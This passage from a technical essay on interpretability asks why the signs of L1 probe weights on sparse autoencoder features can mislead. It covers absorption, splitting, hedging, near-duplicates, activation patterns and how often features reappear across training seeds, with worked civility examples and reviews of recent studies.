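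Near the threshold, which fragments get a weight depends on the sample. With 1,000 comments and λ = 0.008, a fragment generally needs at least ten civil comments to get a weight, and it has nine on average. It gets a weight in a little over 40% of samples. The two fragments' counts are nearly independent, so the probe keeps exactly one of the two in about half of samples. No other feature can substitute for the dropped one, although the result looks like the lasso choosing between near-duplicates.

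A rare fragment can also get the wrong sign if its effect is weak. Suppose a word raises the probability of civility from 50% to 60%, and ten of the 1,000 comments contain it. Fewer than five of those ten will be civil about 17% of the time, and an unpenalised probe will then give the word a negative weight. A penalty of 0.003 removes nearly all of these errors, but only by setting the weight to zero in 95% of samples.

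### An absorbed parent and its child

In the next example, the dictionary has a general gratitude feature (the parent) and a feature for the word "thanks" (the child). Commenters often use "thanks" sarcastically, so only 70% of comments with it are civil (log-odds 0.85), compared with 90% of comments with other expressions of gratitude (2.20) and 10% of comments with none (−2.20).

If the parent fires on every expression of gratitude, including "thanks", then an exact fit needs these weights:

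- **Parent:** 2.20 − (−2.20) = +4.39
- **Child:** 0.85 − 2.20 = −1.35

If the child has absorbed "thanks", the parent does not fire on that word. The child must then raise the log-odds from −2.20 to 0.85 by itself, so its weight is +3.04. The parent's weight is still +4.39, and every prediction is the same as before.

The reason is a change of variables. The absorbed parent's activation is $z_p' = z_p - z_c$, and

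$$w_p z_p + w_c z_c = w_p z_p' + (w_p + w_c)\,z_c$$

Absorption therefore adds the parent's weight to the child's. Both signs are correct, because "thanks" is weaker evidence of civility than other expressions of gratitude but stronger evidence than no gratitude at all. A reader who sees only a feature named "thanks" and its weight can't tell which comparison the weight reflects. The same-sign theorem doesn't rule out opposite signs here, because absorption changes the features.

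Correlation is a poor warning sign here too. If 10% of comments express gratitude and 1% contain "thanks", the parent and child features have a correlation of 0.30 without absorption and −0.03 with it.

An L1 penalty can reduce the negative weight to zero. With the same shares and unlimited data, the child in the ordinary dictionary gets a negative weight only if λ is below about 0.0016. In the dictionary with absorption, it gets a positive weight for any λ below about 0.0059. Between those values, the probe gives "thanks" no weight in the ordinary dictionary and a positive weight in the dictionary with absorption.

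Absorption can also be partial. If the parent still fires on "thanks" at a strength of 1 − δ instead of 1, the child's weight is −1.35 + 4.39δ. This weight changes sign once the parent has lost about 31% of its strength on that word.

### A parent listed alongside its children

Some dictionaries might keep the general feature and also have a token-specific variant for every word it covers. Suppose the general feature's activation equals the sum of the activations of three variants, for "cheers", "grateful" and "thankful". Each comment contains only one of these words, and they should raise the log-odds by 1, 2 and 3 respectively.

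The parent contributes its weight $w_p$ to every word, so an exact fit requires the three children to have weights of $1 - w_p$, $2 - w_p$ and $3 - w_p$. The data don't determine $w_p$. The L1 penalty chooses it by minimising

$$|w_p| + |1 - w_p| + |2 - w_p| + |3 - w_p|$$

| Parent | "cheers" | "grateful" | "thankful" | Sum of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
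| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 6 |

Any parent weight from 1 to 2 gives the smallest sum of absolute weights, so the weight on the "cheers" feature can be anything from −1 to 0. With any of these weights, the token "cheers" raises the predicted log-odds by 1.

The sum is the total distance from $w_p$ to the four points 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a median minimises this total. Moving $w_p$ slightly to the right increases its distance from every point on its left and reduces its distance from every point on its right by the same amount. The total stops falling when there are equally many points on both sides, which is true anywhere between the middle two points, 1 and 2. The tie remains when λ is small and positive, though the ends of the range move slightly.

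Each child's weight is therefore its required log-odds minus the median of all the children's required log-odds and a zero, which accounts for the parent's own penalty. Children below the median get negative weights even when they are evidence for the label.

Adding a fourth word to the family settles the tie, but the weight on "cheers" then depends on the new word, even though nothing about "cheers" itself has changed. If the new word should raise the log-odds by 3, the median becomes 2 and "cheers" gets a weight of −1. If it should raise them by 0.5, the median becomes 1 and "cheers" gets a weight of zero.

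Standardising the features replaces the median with a weighted median, in which each point counts in proportion to its feature's standard deviation. If all three original words occur in 1% of comments, the parent's weight is 1 and the weight on "cheers" is 0. If "cheers" occurs in 0.1%, "grateful" in 1% and "thankful" in 2%, the parent's weight is 2 and the weight on "cheers" is −1. So the sign of a child's weight can depend on how common its siblings are.

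### Suppressors and activation patterns

Suppressors, such as age in the blood-pressure example, have caused similar confusion in brain imaging. A weight doesn't measure a location's marginal association with the task, so its sign doesn't show when the location is more active, but researchers have often read it that way. *A Sparse Representation-Based Algorithm for Pattern Localization in Brain Imaging Data Analysis*, for instance, assumes that a positive weight marks a location that is more active during the task labelled +1.

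In 2014, Haufe and colleagues proposed a rule that converts the weights of a linear model into "activation patterns". *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* states it as

$$A = \Sigma_x\, W\, \Sigma_{\hat s}^{-1}$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, *W* contains the weights, and $\Sigma_{\hat s}$ is the covariance matrix of the model's outputs. A probe has one output, the log-odds $\hat s$, so the pattern for feature *j* is simply

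$$a_j = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(z_j, \hat s)}{\mathrm{var}(\hat s)}$$

*Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* notes that a suppressor containing only noise has a pattern near zero because the noise doesn't covary with the output.

The formula uses only a feature's own activations and the probe's output, so a feature's pattern doesn't change when the probe divides weight differently among related features but gives the same output. Exact duplicates always get identical patterns. In the parent-and-child example, "thanks" has a pattern of +0.016 with or without absorption. In the family of three words, each in 1% of comments, the patterns for "cheers", "grateful" and "thankful" are 0.07, 0.14 and 0.22 for every allowed parent weight.

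Patterns also become stable for near-duplicates. Two of the earlier solutions for features with a correlation of 0.95 had weights of (0.303, 0.103) and (0.005, 0.405). The features' covariances with the output are (0.40, 0.39) for the first solution and (0.39, 0.41) for the second.

The drawback of this stability is that, before the division by var($\hat s$), a pattern is almost the same as the marginal association, which a researcher could calculate without fitting a probe. With squared error, a feature's covariance with the output equals its covariance with the label minus its covariance with the residuals, and the L1 solution keeps the covariance with the residuals between −λ and λ. For a logistic probe, the feature's covariance with the predicted probability, rather than with the log-odds, is within λ of its covariance with the label.

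The rule measures something different from the original weight and doesn't make that weight more trustworthy. In the table of 200 comments, formal address has a negative weight but would have a positive pattern. The pattern for "thanks" is also positive, which doesn't show that the word is a worse sign of civility than other expressions of gratitude. A feature with zero weight can also have a large pattern, so patterns don't show which features the probe uses. Patterns also can't make up for a sample in which a rare feature hardly occurs.

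*Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses only the absolute values of patterns, on the grounds that their signs can still depend on class labels, regularization and correlations between sources. Discarding the signs seems too strict for a probe with a clearly defined positive class, but the concerns about regularization and correlated sources do apply to L1 probes.

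### How training produces absorption and splitting

The examples so far assume that an SAE would learn such features. Researchers test this assumption in toy models by training SAEs on artificial activation vectors. They choose a few directions, called ingredients here to distinguish them from the SAE's features, and decide how often each occurs. Each vector is the sum of the ingredients present, so researchers can check exactly what the SAE has learned.

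Chanin and colleagues built vectors from four orthogonal directions in a 50-dimensional space. The first direction occurred in 25% of vectors and the others in 5% each, all with a strength of 1. They trained an SAE with four features and an L1 penalty on activations. When the directions occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly.

They then made the second ingredient occur only with the first, still in 5% of vectors. The first feature stopped firing whenever the second ingredient was present, and the second feature's decoder direction became the sum of both ingredients. The features for the two independent ingredients were still correct. The gratitude feature that does not fire on "thanks" follows the same pattern.

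Their proof shows why the penalty rewards this. Let δ measure how much of the parent the child has absorbed. When both ingredients are present, the parent's activation is 1 − δ, the child's is 1, and the child's decoder direction supplies the missing δ of the parent. The SAE rebuilds every vector perfectly for any δ from 0 to 1. If both ingredients occur together with probability $p_{11}$ and the parent occurs alone with probability $p_{10}$, the average sum of activations is

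$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

Full absorption lowers this sum from 0.30 to 0.25 with the experiment's probabilities of 0.05 and 0.20. Shi and colleagues point out that the proof compares only solutions within this one family, so it doesn't establish that the best solution overall involves absorption. The proof also lets the child's decoder direction grow longer as δ rises, whereas many SAEs fix the length of every decoder direction at 1.

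A lemma by Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, covers directions of fixed length. The child's activation must then rise to compensate, and the two activations add up to

$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$$

when both ingredients have a strength of 1. This sum still falls steadily, from 2 to about 1.41. The lemma also covers TopK SAEs. Full absorption represents parent and child with one active feature instead of two, which leaves room for another among the *k* allowed. Partial absorption still uses two, so this argument favours only the complete version.

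Jin and colleagues treat splitting the same way, as a concept moving from one feature to another on some inputs. They trace both problems to sparsity rules that consider each input separately, because such rules don't reward an SAE for consistently using the same feature for the same concept. Their comparison involves two features and assumes equally good reconstruction, so it shows that an incentive exists but not what training will find.

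Chanin and colleagues also found partial absorption when they made the toy data less tidy. In one experiment, they varied the strength of the parent ingredient. With both ingredients at 1, the parent feature's activation was 0.22 and the child feature's was 1.27. When the parent ingredient fell to 0.75, the parent feature did not activate. In another experiment, the child ingredient occurred without the parent 5% of the time. When both were present, the parent feature's activation was 0.67 and the child feature's was 1.05.

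If we use these numbers in the civility example, the child's weight must be +1.64 to give the right prediction when the activations on "thanks" are 0.22 and 1.27, but only +0.10 when they are 0.67 and 1.05. The second weight is so close to zero that a slightly different SAE could make it negative.

Splitting can occur without any hierarchy in the data. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, generated points from two round clouds in 100 dimensions, centred on opposite sides of zero. Two features, one per cloud, would describe these data naturally, but an SAE with 1,000 features, built from random samples of the same distribution, had a lower total of reconstruction error and L1 penalty than the best two-feature SAE. This held for penalty coefficients up to about 7, where the two-feature SAE fired on fewer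 than 2% of points. They estimated the losses for unlimited data, so overfitting can't explain the result. When they trained SAEs with many features, those SAEs also used many of them.

They built this toy model to explain a result from GPT-2 Small. They had trained SAEs on its activations for sentences that mention two people and later repeat one of the names. Whether the repeated name was originally first or second is a yes/no property, but the SAEs often spread it over ten or more features. Each feature fired on a small set of sentences with no clear shared meaning, and the sets mostly didn't overlap. A probe for name order would face the problem of rare fragments, and these fragments don't correspond to distinct words that could label them.

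### Features that mix correlated ingredients

An SAE can also blend ingredients into one feature. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied the smallest possible case, an SAE with one feature and data with two orthogonal ingredients. The first ingredient, A, occurred in 25% of vectors. They varied how often the second, B, occurred with and without A:

| Relation | B when A is present | B when A is absent | What the feature learned |
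|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | A only |
| Hierarchical | 20% | never | A plus some of B |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | A plus some of B under a weak L1 penalty, A only under a strong one |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | A minus some of B |

They call this hedging and attribute it to the reconstruction error. When the autoencoder has too few features to represent both ingredients separately, representing both imperfectly gives a lower squared error than representing one perfectly. Raising the L1 penalty didn't help in the hierarchical or negatively correlated case, because mixing the ingredients doesn't make the feature fire more often.

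In the hierarchical case, the feature's cosine similarity with B was about a quarter of its similarity with A. The first principal component, which is the direction of greatest variance, has nearly the same ratio of B to A. It is 0.25, given variances of 0.1875 for A and 0.0475 for B and a covariance of 0.0375. When the covariance is negative, B's share has the opposite sign to A's, as in the last row. A one-feature SAE therefore seems to behave much like a principal component here, although this comparison ignores the SAE's ReLU.

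Widening a dictionary reduces hedging but worsens absorption, because a wider dictionary has room for specific child features. Narrowing it has the opposite effect.

Mixing also occurs in a dictionary with enough features if too few of them are allowed to fire at once. L0 is the average number of active features per input. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) made toy data from five ingredients, each present 40% of the time, so the correct L0 was 2. One ingredient was positively correlated with the other four, which were uncorrelated with each other. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five.

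Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution, but training moved away from it. The features for the four other ingredients each took on a positive component of the shared ingredient, but no component of each other. When the correlations were negative, they took on a negative component of the shared ingredient. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that in language, a feature for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative component of Harry Potter because the two rarely appear together.

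A larger experiment used 50 ingredients with random correlations in a 100-dimensional space, with a correct L0 of 11. An L0 of 18 damaged some features but left many correct, while an L0 of 5 damaged every one. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, against 4.88 for an SAE built from the true ingredients. Choosing SAEs by reconstruction error at that sparsity would reject the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the expected error. Raising L0 later in training didn't fully undo the damage.

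This mixing creates suppressors in a probe. Suppose one feature's activation equals ingredient A plus a quarter of ingredient B, and another feature measures B alone. If the label depends only on A, the exact weights are +1 on the mixed feature and −0.25 on B's feature. If the mixed feature instead contains a negative quarter of B, the weight on B's feature becomes +0.25. B has no effect on the label in either case, so the sign of its weight shows only which way the SAE mixed the ingredients. A reader would have no reason to suspect this if the mixed feature had a simple name such as "French poetry".

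### What toy models leave open

Toy models show that ordinary training objectives can produce these SAE features, even from simple data whose underlying features are known. They can't show how common these SAE features are when the SAE is trained on a language model, because that depends on how many underlying features the model uses, how often they occur and how they are correlated, which nobody knows for a real model. Absorption rates therefore have to be measured in SAEs trained on language models.

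The data are also simpler than a language model's activations. Most of the experiments above add together orthogonal directions, often with a fixed strength. In a language model, the directions can overlap, and some concepts may not correspond to a single direction.

A harder problem is deciding what counts as a mistake. In a toy model, a feature that mixes A and B is wrong because the experimenter put A and B in separately. But Shi and colleagues note that a language model might merge correlated concepts, in which case a mixed feature would describe the model correctly. Makelov and colleagues make a similar point about splitting. A property that seems binary to a person may not be part of the best sparse description of the model's activations.

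## Measurements of redundancy in trained sparse autoencoders

To measure splitting and absorption in a real language model, researchers need a concept whose true cases they can check, so that they can tell when an inactive feature should have fired. Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a token. They looked for features that detect it in SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B. These SAEs had about 16,000 or 65,000 features.

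### Splitting and absorption rates

To test for splitting, they first trained an L1-penalised probe for each letter. They ranked the features by the size of their weights and fitted an ordinary logistic probe to the top *k* only, a procedure called k-sparse probing. They raised *k* from 1 to 15 and tracked the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases the probe finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. They counted the concept as split if adding one more feature raised F1 by more than 0.03. For the letter L in one SAE, the second feature added about 0.08 and each later one less than 0.01, which is consistent with a split into lowercase and capital "L".

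This test finds features that complement each other. It does not count near-duplicates, because they add almost nothing to F1, and it can miss a token-specific variant that covers only a few of a letter's tokens. By this measure, sparser SAEs split letters into more features on average.

The test for absorption starts from failures. For each letter, Chanin and colleagues collected the tokens on which none of the split features fired, although a probe on the model's raw activation vector classified them correctly. They then estimated the effect of ablating each active feature on the model's score for the correct letter, relative to its mean score for the other letters. They counted a case as absorption if two things were true:

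- One feature's effect was larger than any other's by at least 1.0.
- That feature's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the raw probe's direction. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for orthogonal ones.)

The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of tokens that the raw probe classified correctly.

The feature for "short" shows why the test needs ablation. Its cosine similarity with the "starts with S" probe was 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating it had a far larger effect than ablating any other feature. When Chanin and colleagues first removed the probe's direction from it, the effect disappeared.

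*A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) found absorption in every language-model SAE it tested, including smaller sets for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. It varied widely between letters and showed no clear pattern across layers. The paper plots these rates but doesn't tabulate them, so the trends are easier to use than the exact values. More training data doesn't reliably reduce absorption. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai et al., 2026) found that SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens often had less absorption than ones trained on 500 million.

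Chanin and colleagues think their rates are underestimates, because the test excludes partial absorption and cases in which several features absorb a letter feature together. But absorption may be unusually common in spelling. Every word has a first letter, so any feature for a particular word could absorb a letter feature, whereas far fewer features could absorb one for a concept like gratitude. The rates for first letters therefore may not apply to concepts in general.

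In the spelling results, one or two features clearly stood out for most letters. Choosing the top feature by L1 probe weight gave nearly the same F1 scores as choosing it by similarity to the raw probe.

### Near-duplicates within one dictionary

Near-duplicates seem to be much rarer than split or absorbed features. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on the small language model Pythia-70m. Near-duplicates made up about 0% of the features that ever fired at all three sparsity levels. They also correlated the activations of each feature that reappears across training runs with those of the feature in the same dictionary that had the closest decoder direction. The median correlation was at most 0.03.

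If this holds for larger models, a probe's inputs will rarely include two features with a correlation of 0.95 on single tokens. But many probes work on whole texts and sum or average activations over all tokens. Features for "Madam" and "Chair" never fire on the same token, but they would fire in mostly the same comments. Pooling could therefore turn fragments into near-duplicates, which token-level correlations wouldn't reveal. The comparison also covered only neighbours with similar decoder directions, and features with quite different directions can still fire together.

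### How often features reappear after retraining

Retraining an SAE from a different random seed gives a new dictionary. Features have no fixed order, so researchers must match them between dictionaries before comparing their probe weights. If a feature doesn't reappear in the new dictionary, its weight has no counterpart to be compared with.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) paired features one-to-one between autoencoders to maximize total cosine similarity, once using the encoder rows and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings and both similarities were at least 0.7. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) also matched features one-to-one, but they reported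 the mean correlation of the matched features instead of the share above a cut-off.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* uses a simpler rule, which Lim and colleagues adopted. A feature counts as reappearing if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of any feature in the other SAE.

| Study | SAE | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 features | 30% shared between two seeds |
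| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, 32,000 features | 42% shared between two seeds |
| Song and colleagues | TopK, on language-model activations | Mean correlation about 0.80 |
| *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* | GPT-2, 16,000 features, *k* = 64 | Mean chance of reappearing about 0.75, from 96 seeds |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m, 8,192 features, *k* = 64, 128 and 256 | 64.2%, 55.7% and 3.4% reappear in both other seeds |

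GPT-2 features varied widely around the average of 0.75. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, which the study calls stable, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%, which it calls unstable. The remaining 38% reappeared in between 5% and 95% of the other runs.

Unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, and stable ones on 0.44%. The unstable features also responded more to the surface form of words. When a language model described the features, it used the word "substring" for 39% of the unstable ones and 11% of the stable ones, and the word "phrase" for 4% of the unstable ones and 32% of the stable ones. Typical unstable features fired on words starting with "Tro" or containing "cran". Removing unstable features from the SAE's output harmed reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features.

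A feature can have a plausible description and still lack a close match in another SAE. Paulo and Belrose found a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations whose description predicted its activations well, but its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. The GPT-2 researchers also trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Hardly any of those features were stable, but their descriptions could get high scores.

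### Shared subspaces

However, unstable features do share some structure across seeds. In the GPT-2 study, the subspace that best fitted the unstable decoder directions from one seed also fitted those from other seeds well. The unstable directions had an effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions they spread over, of about 59–65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable directions.

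One explanation for the instability is that SAEs trained with different seeds represent the same region of activation space with different axes. The researchers tested this on artificial data in 32 dimensions, built from 80 ordinary directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the ordinary directions almost every time. The directions in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though the SAEs recovered something close to the plane. This shows that the mechanism is enough to cause instability, but not that it causes every unstable feature in GPT-2.

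### Predicting stability from one training run

Training dozens of SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict feature stability from a single SAE. They gave a classifier six statistics for each feature, such as how often it fires and how strongly. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.869 at *k* = 64, meaning it ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one about 87% of the time. Activation frequency alone gave an AUROC of 0.610.

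The best single predictor of stability was crowding, the average cosine similarity between a feature's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. It scored 0.816 on its own, and more crowded features were more stable. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, since a crowded region seems to leave more freedom in where to put each feature. They checked whether crowded features merely had more chances to land near something in the other SAE. Matched features fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, and the agreement was highest in the most crowded regions. The second-best matches hardly fired together.

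Someone with only one SAE could use the classifier to flag, with little compute, features that may not survive retraining. The classifier must first be trained on labels from several seeds, but only once, and it may need adjusting for other models. When Lim and colleagues applied a classifier trained on Pythia-70m to GPT-2, it scored 0.772 with the statistics rescaled for GPT-2 and 0.414, worse than chance, without rescaling.

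### Why the figures differ

Studies disagree partly because they report different quantities. In the Pythia-70m SAEs, the average best-match cosine was 0.79, close to the 0.80 from Song and colleagues, yet only 64% of features were stable. An average can be high while a large minority of features match badly. The results also depend on the number of seeds. In GPT-2, 75% of features have a match in a typical second SAE, but only 52% have one in nearly all of the other SAEs.

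A stricter cut-off lowered the share of stable features for every type of SAE in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Replacing the nearest match with a one-to-one pairing gave nearly the same set of matched features in that study, and Paulo and Belrose also found that this choice hardly changed their result.

The SAEs themselves differ too:

- **Active features per token.** In GPT-2, raising *k* from 32 to 80 lowered the stable share from 62% to 50% and raised the unstable share from 5% to 12%. The collapse at *k* = 256 in Pythia-70m is partly due to dead features, which never fire and made up 69% of that dictionary. But only about 16% of its live features were stable.
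- **Type of SAE.** With an average of 62 active features, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty had 81% stable and 0.3% unstable features in GPT-2. They reconstructed the activations less accurately than TopK SAEs did.
- **Width.** Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in wider dictionaries. Their Llama SAE was four times as wide as their Pythia one, so the lower figure for Llama can't be put down to the model alone.
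- **Training length.** Longer training helps up to a point. In GPT-2, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of seed dependence, because allowing more active features reduces absorption but also reduces the overlap between seeds.

Most of these figures may overstate agreement between SAEs. Paulo and Belrose, the GPT-2 researchers, and Lim and colleagues each fed the training data to all their SAEs in the same order, which probably makes the dictionaries easier to match. Public collections can be even less informative about seed stability. DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every Gemma Scope SAE started from the same seed.

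Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on different amounts of data and compared each with one trained on 500 million tokens. In one Gemma-2-2B configuration, the share of strictly matched features was 2% for an SAE trained on 5 million tokens and 29% for one trained on 50 million. Single-feature probes had similar accuracy to those on the full-data SAE at every amount of data, so two dictionaries can support similarly accurate probes while sharing very few features.

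### When two features count as the same

Most of these matching rules compare decoder directions, but a probe never uses the decoder. It uses only the activations. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, separate three kinds of similarity. Decoder similarity is the cosine between the two directions. Activation similarity measures whether the features fire together:

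$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{\mathrm{mean}(z_j z_k)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{mean}(z_j^2)\,\mathrm{mean}(z_k^2)}}$$

Causal similarity compares how the model's output changes when each feature is ablated.

They prove that even if both SAEs reconstruct every activation vector perfectly, two features can have a decoder similarity of 1 and an activation similarity of 0, or the reverse. Feature splitting is one way the two measures can disagree. Suppose one SAE has a general gratitude feature, and another divides its cases among four features with the same decoder direction. If each of the four has a quarter of the original feature's mean squared activation, its decoder similarity with the original is 1, but its activation similarity is only $\sqrt{1/4}$ = 0.5.

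Causal similarity depends on both of the others. If the rest of the language model were linear, and a matrix *J* converted changes in the activation vector into changes in the output, then to a good approximation it would be

$$\rho_{jk}\,\cos(J d_j,\, J d_k)$$

where $d_j$ and $d_k$ are the decoder directions. Features that never fire together would then have a causal similarity of zero, however similar their directions are. Features with orthogonal directions could have the same effect on the output if *J* mapped both directions onto the same one. Real language models aren't linear, so this holds only approximately and for small changes.

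Activation similarity is the most relevant of the three measures for an L1 probe, because it determines which features compete for weight. But even features with identical activations can get different weights. In the earlier example, the "thanks" feature had a weight of −1.35 in an ordinary dictionary and +3.04 after it had absorbed its parent. Both versions fire on exactly the same comments, so their activation similarity is 1. If the parent and child directions are orthogonal and equally strong, the absorbed version points halfway between them, and its cosine with the ordinary version is about 0.71, just above the usual cut-off of 0.7. Both measures would count the two versions as the same feature, but their weights have opposite signs because the parent feature has changed.

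### Coherence and sparse recovery

A dictionary is coherent if many of its decoder directions are similar. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, treat the encoder as a fast approximation to a lasso that rebuilds each activation vector from a few decoder directions. They link coherence to the irrepresentable condition that Zhao and Yu studied, and state that the large dictionaries used for language models necessarily violate it. High coherence makes a violation more likely, but the general claim seems too strong, since a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can satisfy the condition if the directions are nearly orthogonal and few are active at once.

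An experiment on the effect of coherence used artificial data with 1,024 directions in 256 dimensions, with 16 directions active at a time. When the directions were independent, all the SAE types worked reasonably well. When every direction shared a large common component, TopK SAEs left more than 95% of their features dead at typical sparsity levels. A new design with an added penalty on squared activations reduced the share of dead features to about 41%.

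None of these SAEs used the extra loss term that normally revives dead features. Lim and colleagues used such a term, and only 0.17% of their features were dead at *k* = 64. The experiment therefore shows a weakness in the basic training method but isn't a guide to how many features will die in a typical SAE.

It also doesn't show that the condition fails for a probe, because a probe's condition concerns the covariances of feature activations across texts rather than the similarity of decoder directions, as in SAE training. Features with very similar directions could rarely fire together, and the nearest neighbours in Pythia-70m seem to behave this way. Checking the condition for a probe therefore requires the activations on the probe's own texts.

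### Consequences for the sign of a weight

If a feature doesn't reappear after retraining, a claim such as "the feature for words starting with 'Tro' counts against civility" applies to only one dictionary, and the weight's sign can't be reproduced in a dictionary that lacks the feature. Bootstrapping the texts wouldn't reveal this problem, because every resample would use the same dictionary. Unstable features also tend to be rare, so their weights are more sensitive to the sample even within one dictionary.

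A shared subspace doesn't determine the sign of a probe weight either. Suppose a label depends on one direction in a plane. One SAE represents the plane with two features, at 20° and 110° from that direction. An unpenalised linear probe gives them weights of cos 20° = 0.94 and cos 110° = −0.34. Another SAE has features at −20° and 70°, which get weights of 0.94 and 0.34. For inputs between 20° and 70°, both SAEs can reconstruct the activations exactly, and the two probes make identical predictions. The features at 110° and 70° have a cosine similarity of 0.77, so they would count as a match, but their weights have opposite signs.

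None of these studies measured how often this happens, because none compared probe weights across seeds. That would require fitting a probe with the same texts, labels and penalty to dictionaries from several seeds and comparing the signs of the weights on matched features. Stability rates for whole dictionaries can't replace this test, because a probe uses only a small subset of features. An L1 penalty favours common features, which tend to be more stable, so the selected features might reappear more often than average. But if the label depends on particular words or spellings, the probe could select more surface-form features, which are the least likely to reappear.

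## Experiments with L1 probes on sparse autoencoder features

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, fitted SAE probes to 113 yes/no classification tasks and compared them with probes that don't use an SAE. The tasks range from whether a headline ran on the front page to whether a sentence is grammatical. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Run the language model on each text and keep the activation vector at the last token, which can reflect everything before it.
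2. Pass this vector through the SAE's encoder to get one activation per feature.
3. Compare each feature's mean activation in training texts with and without the label, and keep the *k* features with the largest absolute difference.
4. Fit a logistic probe to those *k* features with an L1 penalty, at ten penalty strengths.
5. Choose the strength that gives the highest AUC on validation texts, then measure AUC on separate test texts. AUC is the ranking score called AUROC above.

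The activations came from layer 20 of the language model Gemma-2-9B, and the Gemma Scope SAEs had about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million features. The probes used a *k* of 16 when the goal was easy interpretation and 128 when the goal was accuracy. Most tasks had up to 1,024 training texts, and the test sets averaged 1,945 texts.

The competing methods included ordinary logistic regression on the raw activation vector, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method with the best validation AUC, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. They picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. SAE probes also didn't help when training data were scarce, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong. The results on Llama-3.1-8B were similar.

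SAE probes looked more promising when they used every token instead of only the last one. On 60 of the tasks, SAE probes that took each feature's maximum over the text beat the last-token baseline 19.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% for last-token SAE probes. The 19.6% fell to 8.7% when the baseline could also use every token.

Accuracy therefore gives little reason to prefer an SAE probe. The main reason to use one is that people can interpret its features and weights, so it is important that the weights are reliable.

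### How preselection gathers related features

The third step considers each feature separately. If a share π of the texts have the label, then

$$\mathrm{cov}(z_j, y) = \pi(1-\pi)\,(\bar z_{j,1} - \bar z_{j,0})$$

where the two means are the feature's average activations with and without the label. Ranking features by this difference is the same as ranking them by their marginal association with the label, and it ignores how they relate to each other. If the best feature has five near-duplicates, all six have nearly the largest difference, so they take six of the 16 places while adding little more information than one. The L1 penalty then has to divide weight among features that overlap more than features in the dictionary usually do.

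Splitting has a different effect: each fragment has only part of the concept's mean difference, so the rarer ones may miss the cut.

Preselection removes one source of puzzling weight signs by excluding features with no marginal association, such as age in the blood-pressure example. But it would still select the formal address feature in the table of 200 comments, which has a positive mean difference and a negative weight.

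One of the tasks asks whether a text contains the phrase "living room". Kantamneni and colleagues list the eight features with the largest mean differences, together with the AUC of each feature on the original English texts and on French translations:

| Description of the feature | AUC, English | AUC, French |
|---|---|---|
| Living rooms or parlors | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Settings, especially indoor spaces | 0.87 | 0.62 |
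| Rooms or enclosed spaces | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Locations within a house | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Places and attractions, often in travel | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Numbers, dates and measurements | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Technical terms | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Laboratory objects and materials | 0.73 | 0.65 |

Four of the eight descriptions are about rooms or parts of a house. This suggests that the features overlap, though only their correlations could confirm it. The first feature separates the English texts almost perfectly, so a probe could give the other seven a wide range of weights and still have an AUC near 1.

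### Why AUC cannot reveal unstable weights

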